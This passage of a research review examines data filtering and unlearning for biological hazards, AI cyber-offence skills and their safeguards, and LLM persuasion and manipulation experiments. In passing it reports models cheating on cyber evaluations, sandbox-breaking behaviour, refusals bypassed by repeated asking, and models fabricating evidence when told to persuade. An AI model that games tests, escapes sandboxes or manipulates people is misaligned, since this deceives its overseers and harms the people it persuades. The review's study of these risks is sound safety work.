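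*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested that safeguard by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The study then had the models rank mutations by their effects and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, using the same rank correlation as the studies of capability. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation on non-viral proteins by 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore kept 99% of the gain from scale on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones.

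This is one of the clearest cases of a filter removing one ability and sparing another, but the 36% figure is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 60%, and the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the filter made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. The filtered models also improved on viral proteins with size, so a large filtered model may do better on them than a small unfiltered one.

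### What it costs to bring the knowledge back

Removal that lasts ten times as long as suppression can still be reversed. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both figures assume that someone already has the removed data and knows how to train a model.

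Obtaining the data may be the harder part. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and these are only harmless proxies. Material that would teach a model something dangerous should be harder to collect. Data for protein models is much easier to obtain, since most relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in controlling access to the data. When they removed only some virus families, the models' performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that the models could not generalize to them from the rest.

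The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how little medicine a model learns from filtered data. It does not directly measure how much retraining would restore that knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that restoring it after token filtering took only 1.3 to 2.2 times as much retraining as after document filtering, depending on the size of the model.

They also tested a way to make recovery harder. They filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, used some of those documents for a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at predicting the right answers to test questions.

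| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Retraining needed to recover medicine (document filtering = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| RMU, after training | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 20.4 |

The improvement grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest models to an impressive twentyfold. But recovering the medical knowledge still took only about 2 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data.

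### What a vaccine researcher would lose

The table also shows that every method damaged biology, the nearest subject the experimenters wanted to keep, much more than subjects further away. With document filtering, the damage to biology was about a third as large as the damage to medicine, and the damage elsewhere was close to zero. Adding suppression during training lowered the ratio for biology to about a seventh, so better methods can reduce the damage to biology, but none eliminated it.

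Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. If a fact serves both purposes, even a perfect filter would make it unavailable for both. For example, a vaccine designer who wants to know how a virus might mutate needs the ability that the protein filter weakened.

*Deep Ignorance* reports no measured loss of harmless biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this with school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. The test was a reasonable way to check that the filter spared ordinary knowledge, but it did not measure the loss to the users who would be most affected.

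A general assistant may have very few users who work on viruses. If they are one in a thousand and the filter halves the model's value to them, the average loss in value across all users is 0.05%. The same filter could remove much of the reason for a pharmaceutical company to buy a model. A developer could give vetted researchers a version that keeps the knowledge, but someone would have to decide which researchers to trust.

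Removing hazardous knowledge can also weaken a model's own defence against the hazard. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. A programmer who never asks about hacking could then end up with less secure code.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well on behaviour than on facts. Other researchers have removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data and then taught the models to refuse harmful requests. These models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested one set of these models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist retraining any better than the unfiltered ones.

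One suggested reason that filtering training data works better on hazardous knowledge than on bad behaviour is that the knowledge is more specific. The details of a laboratory technique appear in a small share of documents, and a model trained without those documents cannot easily produce them. Being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no particular fact, so there is no small set of documents to remove. Rathi and Radford offer a compatible explanation for why it is easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions than toxic remarks. A model trained without medical text can recognise a medical question because the words are unfamiliar, but a toxic remark uses words that appear many times in harmless sentences in the training data.

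This is still speculation, and the experiments differ in other ways, but it fits the results on both sides. It also means that success with WMDP is no reason to be confident that filtering can remove a model's tendency to deceive or flatter. A model may even need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

Commercial practice does not always follow this division. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out personal data and "not safe for work" content before training, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Beam's developers relied on further training to teach the model safe behaviour. Removing personal data fits the division because a telephone number is a precise fact, and Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning. Sexual content fits less clearly because it is partly a matter of style.

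It is hard to judge how much hazardous knowledge the largest developers remove. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Researchers from Anthropic took part in the experiments on token filtering and removable parameters. Those experiments used small models and topics that stood in for hazardous knowledge, so they don't show how the company trains Claude.

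### What a model can look up or work out

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested their models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. They lacked the facts but could still read and apply scientific text, the same ability that makes a model useful to a student or a doctor.

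Suppression after training helped here because it made the models worse at both remembering and using hazardous passages. The two approaches therefore complement each other, but no combination the team tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing text.

O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little. This is reassuring for a simple fact, but less so for information scattered across fifty technical papers that a novice could find but not understand.

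Barez and colleagues raise a related problem. A model may be able to assemble a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge. For example, it could work out how to exploit a security flaw by combining basic programming concepts. In this case no document contains the hazard, so a filter would have to remove the programming knowledge itself. This probably matters more for cybersecurity than for biology. A capable model can learn a good deal about a program by reading its code, but it cannot reason its way to the result of an experiment on a virus if that result depends on details that only the experiment could show.

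Better models could make both problems worse. Filtering became more effective with scale in three sets of experiments (Rathi and Radford; Roland et al.; Maiwald et al.), but the largest model in any of them had 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford think the trend could reverse, and that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses or from a handful it finds by searching. If so, filtering out facts would delay a capable model more than stop it.

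Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still be useful even then. A model that does not already know the answer has to search for it or reason towards it at length, which gives the developer's monitoring systems much more to examine than a short answer from memory would. This is a good argument for a model that runs on a company's servers, but it does not apply to an open-weight model on someone's own computer, where the developer cannot see the searches or the reasoning.

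## Does skill at cyberattack come apart from skill at programming?

Filtering works best on specific facts, and breaking into software depends much less on those. An attacker's most useful source is often the program's own code, so a model could fail a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity and still trace a flaw through code it is given.

### Finding, repairing and exploiting a flaw

Programmers always make assumptions about the input their programs will receive. The author of a program that displays pictures may assume that each picture is as large as its file states. If the program never checks, a file that states a false size could make it malfunction. Finding this flaw requires noticing the missing check. Repairing it requires knowing what the rest of the program relies on, so that the repair doesn't break something else. Exploiting it means using it to make the program do something its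 owner never allowed, and that requires working out what happens after the assumption fails. All three tasks involve predicting what code will do with input its author never considered, which programmers also do whenever they debug.

Defenders need models that can both find and exploit flaws. Exploiting a flaw is usually harder than finding it, so a developer might hope to build a model that can only find and repair flaws, but a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and shows how urgent it is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly credits skill at exploitation for the low number of false alarms from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. Without that skill,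 the companies' staff would have had to do more of the checking.

### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, largely because of its cyber skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that instead gave the model to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for security work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in video software was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without catching it. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity,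 and Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that its cyber skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic's launch announcement also attributes these skills to the model's strength in coding and reasoning as an agent, but does not discuss whether the training included security tasks. Even without dedicated training, a model that learns from public code will see many reports of old flaws and fixes for them.

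OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, which makes it less likely that the result came from something specific to Anthropic's training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, believes attack skills are increasingly emerging as a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time. The first row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The others come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026).

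| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Turn a known flaw into a working exploit (ExploitGym) | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| Take full control of a browser component (ExploitBench) | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

Replacing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 would cut successes on ExploitGym by 90% but the score on CyberGym, which tests reproducing flaws, by only 19%. These results suggest that a slightly weaker model would lose most of the offensive skill and keep most of the defensive skill, though the 19% probably understates the loss because Epoch AI considers CyberGym close to its ceiling. Opus 4.6 is also worse at ordinary programming and many other things that users want.

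A fairly small improvement in general skill may also have caused the gap in exploits. An exploit often needs several steps to work in a row. If a model completes each of five steps 60% of the time, it completes all five about 8% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes all five 59% of the time. A developer who wants to keep exploits rare by limiting success at each step has to stop improving skills that other programming tasks also depend on.

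### The UK institute's tests

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers both short challenges and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to take over from the inside. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

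| Result published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before. Zero Energy is harder. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in, so the two OpenAI models had to find routes its designers had not intended. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing,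 according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

These networks were easier targets than a well-run company because nobody was defending them and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. In the December test, the institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The scores also need some caution because models sometimes cheat. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in July the institute found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

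In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 its estimate had been 8 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

### How large was the jump?

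Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the tests measure how well a model develops exploits, and Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview made a large advance in that skill.

It is much less sure about finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws published was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview's results for curl, a heavily audited piece of software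 that people had already checked with several AI scanners, contained one minor flaw and four false alarms.

Only one of the tests in Epoch AI's index focuses explicitly on defence, so researchers can measure a model's skill at attack much better than its skill at defence. If a developer weakened a model's attack skills, researchers could measure how much help attackers had lost, but probably not how much worse the model had become at reviewing a hospital's software.

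### Trying to weaken only the attack skills

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public a week after announcing Project Glasswing. The company said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than the model's other abilities. The Decoder reported that Anthropic "deliberately throttles" cyber capabilities, but Anthropic had said only that it tried to reduce them.

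Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how much cyber skill the training removed. Opus 4.7 was worse at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training's effect. Ordinary work did not obviously suffer. Anthropic reports better software engineering than in Opus 4.6, especially on the hardest tasks, and the model's score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. But Opus 4.7 could still be worse at programming than it would have been without the training.

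Opus 4.7 kept some attack skill. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 flawed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were the only models to exploit one contract in particular. A single contract can't show whether the training had any effect, but Opus 4.7 could still carry out an attack that Opus 4.6 could not.

A better test would compare two copies of one model, one trained with the intervention and one without. If the intervention reduced success at exploits by 80% but at code review and ordinary programming by only 2%, and brief retraining did not restore the attack skill, that skill would be largely separable from programming skill.

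In addition to the weakening, Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 safeguards that detect and block risky requests, and invited security professionals to apply for fuller access. A later public model, Opus 5.5, was good at finding flaws when its safeguards were switched off. It rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 89.6% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

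### One model, two products

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Classifiers, which are programs that sort requests, block Fable from generating exploits or doing penetration testing (attacking a client's system with permission to test its security). When they block a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

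The arrangement restricts access in three ways. Classifiers separate requests by content. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program separates users, and since October it has had three tiers of access. Claude Security restricts how the model is used, letting companies with an enterprise subscription have Mythos 5.2 scan their code without joining the programme. This comes close to offering the defensive service alone, although the underlying model is still capable of cyberattacks.

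The restriction should barely affect people who never ask about security. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Fable 5's scores were broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not trigger, and similar to those of Opus 4.8 where they did. On one test of complete attacks in Epoch AI's collection, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Sending such a request to Opus 4.8 instead therefore cuts the success rate by about 55%. That reduces the harm from intruders, but it also reduces the service to penetration testers without approval by the same amount. Anthropic has limited who can use the skill at cyberattack, but that skill is still as entangled with programming skill as before.

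Restrictions on cybersecurity requests do the most harm to people who have a legitimate reason to attack systems but no organisation to vouch for them, such as students and freelance testers. They can also block programmers whose harmless work looks like hacking. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If so, most of the requests it no longer blocks must have been harmless, and better classifiers have reduced the harm to legitimate users without making the model less capable.

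An approved user could still have bad intentions, or an intruder could steal their account. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners, it monitored them for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because blocking would have interrupted their defensive work.

### When anyone can download the skill

These restrictions depend on Anthropic keeping the model on computers it controls or trusts. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses that option on release. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of the institute's tasks, but the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

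The institute compared open-weight models with closed ones in July 2026. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it performed about as well as those released seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Open-weight models were also cheap to run. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5, the comparable closed model, cost $12.50 on tasks that both solved every time.

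That comparison used closed models from before the April 2026 jump, and the institute warned that it could not predict how quickly open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If the same lag applies to Mythos 5.2, a model with similar attack skills could be free to download by about June 2027.

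Restricting the closed model would then have given defenders about half a year to search for flaws with better tools than most attackers had. The delay is useful only if they repair what they find. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws in the Firefox browser. Yet Mythos 5.2 found flaws at roughly twice the rate of the previous version, so even a team that has worked on the problem all year still has flaws to find.

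### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming mail. They think developers too often look for safety in the model itself. They give the example of a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be identical to that of an honest business email, because the harmful part is in whatever the sender attaches, so a model asked to write the text cannot distinguish the two. If the model refuses all such requests, honest users lose a useful service, and if it accepts them, criminals can use it too.

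Finding flaws fits their argument well, because a program's owner and an intruder can send the same code with the same question. Fable and Mythos fit it too. Anthropic offers one model to the public in one form and only to approved organisations in another, so its judgement about safety has to depend on the safeguards and the users as well as the model.

The argument is weaker for outputs that rarely have a harmless purpose. In its plans for monitoring Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected many harmless requests for finding flaws, some for exploits, and almost none for computer worms, which spread by themselves from machine to machine. A developer can therefore have its model refuse to write worms without knowing anything about the user, and this will affect hardly anyone with a good purpose. An attacker may still get help with parts of a worm by splitting the job into requests that each look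 like ordinary debugging.

Context also can't supply an ability that the model lacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over Zero Energy even with its safeguards off, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The user's intentions determine whether an attack is attempted, but its success depends partly on the model's abilities. This matters most when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's parameters. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all this and still say that the amount of harm doesn't depend on the model alone.

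Their preference for outside defences is sound for software, because a patch protects against human attackers as well as every AI model. But patches take time to write and longer to reach every machine. Epoch AI expects that if skills like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, defenders would have to install patches much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. A browser that updates itself overnight can keep up, but a hospital that updates its equipment once a year would get little protection from a six-month delay in those skills becoming widely available.

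## Does persuasive power rise with general competence?

A good teacher and a propagandist both need to know the subject, explain it clearly and work out why someone is still unconvinced. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, gives the usual reason to expect better models to be more persuasive. Larger models tend to be better at understanding language, writing coherently and reasoning, which can make their arguments more convincing. If so, a developer could make a model less persuasive only by making it worse at explaining things.

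Persuasive skill has good uses. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and other unfounded claims. They attribute this to the facts and evidence the model gave, rather than to any special trust in machines. But someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can also ask a model for facts and evidence.

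### What makes a model more persuasive

In 2024 it looked as if models would soon stop getting more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write short messages on ten American policy issues. They then surveyed 25,982 people, who read a model's message, a human's message or none. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points, and the effect grew with the natural logarithm of the model's size, measured in parameters:

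gain in persuasion = 1.26 points × ln(new size / old size)

A tenfold increase in model size added about 2.9 points, whether from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (*PNAS*, 2025) suggests that larger models were more persuasive mostly because of basic competence. Small models sometimes wrote garbled text, strayed off the subject or failed to argue for the assigned side. After adjusting for these mistakes, the researchers found that model size had no significant effect on persuasiveness. The best models never made these mistakes, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to stop rising soon.

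A competent model can use more of its ability in a conversation than in a single message, because it can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The table shows how much each change to the model or its instructions added.

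| Change | Added shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 points |
| Ten times the training compute, models with identical chat training | 1.83 points |
| Training for persuasion, open-weight models | 2.32 points |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.63 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Personal tailoring | 0.43 points |

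To make chatbots more persuasive, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations had no significant effect.

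Personal tailoring, which many people had feared most, had the smallest effect. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had already found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage from either tailoring or interaction, though the much larger British study contradicts their result on interaction.

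Scale is only part of competence, since developers also improve models through later training. In the British study, two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues predict a smaller difference, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in compute, and they found no reliable link between scale and persuasion among commercial models. The newer GPT-4o may have been more competent in general, or its training may have unintentionally favoured persuasive answers. OpenAI has not published enough about the training for outsiders to tell.

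### Newer models against adverts and debaters

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) concludes that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. In August 2025, four chatbots raised support for giving unauthorised immigrants cheaper college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Earlier work with an older model had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

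Their comparison of newer models fits the conclusion less well. In arguments about the minimum wage that November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 16.7% of participants, GPT-5 14.5%, Gemini 3 13.6% and Grok 4 10.7%, after subtracting the change in a control group. Grok 4 ranked last but was a capable model. It had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge. Four models are too few for a useful correlation, but the results suggest that models of similar ability can differ a good deal in persuasiveness.

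*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for weeks and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat |
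|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI, average of the first two studies | 13.9 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

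The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by about 30%, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Participants also rated its arguments lower, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by 11.8 points out of 100. A speed limit would therefore make a chatbot less persuasive partly by making it teach people less, as the argument for entanglement predicts.

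### True facts and false ones

In the *Science* study, the number of factual claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. In the contest with debaters, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and 12 under the limit. A model that knows more and can find the relevant fact quickly has more claims to offer, which ties this kind of persuasion to competence.

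The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the *Science* study, fact-checking software rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but telling the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The newer version was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Yet lying itself didn't seem to help, since telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information led it to make more false claims without making it more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

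Experiments with voters found a similar problem. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and found larger effects than video adverts typically have. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots were not always accurate, especially when they supported right-wing positions.

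Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that this instruction helped Claude and Grok but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with larger shifts in opinion than citing sources, but the experimenters had not assigned these tactics at random. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 points. Giving information changed attitudes, but they found no evidence that it drove actions. The link between competence and persuasion is therefore better established for opinions than for behaviour.

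### Removing deception and keeping the explanation

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could lose its power to mislead people without losing its power to correct them. The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The table shows the change in belief on a 100-point scale.

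| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

OpenAI's own safeguards made little difference, but a short instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by 62%. It cut the useful effect by only 15%, a drop that could be due to chance. By this measure, much of the harm can be removed while keeping most of the benefit. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts.

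An instruction is easy to delete, so it matters more whether developers can train a model to behave this way. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four leading models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theory and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2 was no less capable of constructing an argument, so its reluctance to mislead probably came from training.

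Emotional pressure also seems easy to drop. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told one version to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the policy experiments, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of that version's replies and 8.8% of the other version's, but the two did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or offered to sign a petition. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. In finance and health, however, the manipulative version did better on some measures.

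Deliberate optimisation is even easier to give up, because a developer can choose not to train a model to pick the most persuasive reply. Flattery is harder to judge because none of these experiments isolates it. However, sycophancy barely changed as Gemini became more capable, which suggests that it also depends on training.

### Where informing ends and manipulating begins

Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts and sound reasons that they can examine for themselves. Manipulation bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the evidence. Software can count false claims and threats fairly accurately, but it is much worse at judging whether a set of true claims gives a false impression.

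Even under the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Lawyers and campaigners routinely do the same, and few people would want to ban the practice. We also can't rely on listeners to tell honest persuasion from dishonest. In the contest with debaters, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

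Giving readers more accurate claims than they have time to examine could also be a kind of manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that opinions formed without much scrutiny should fade faster. They found that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect over the following months as human persuaders did, which is mild evidence against this kind of manipulation.

Whether removing deception makes the service worse depends on the customer. A student who wants to understand the minimum wage loses nothing if the chatbot stops inventing statistics. A political campaign wants votes, and if it had to give up the persuasion training that took Llama-3.1-8B from 6 points to 9, it would lose a third of the persuasive effect. An honest campaign would lose less from a ban on fabrication, since fabrication did not seem to help, but it might have to accept a chatbot that makes fewer claims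 so that someone could check them.

User ratings are also a biased measure of the service. In Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, people rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and less adversarial than the one that debunked them. A developer who trained only on such ratings could mistake honesty for lower quality. The definition of the service has to include accuracy from the start, or removing deception will seem to make the service worse.

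### From changed opinions to harm

A change of opinion is not in itself a harm. In Hackenburg and colleagues' final experiment, the AI persuaded people to give Save the Children an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, which most people would call a good result. The AI's effect in the political conversations also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later.

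The participants were also paid and had agreed to a conversation. Nature Asia (2025) notes that people in the voter experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use by building a chatbot and giving it to 3,160 people for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally.

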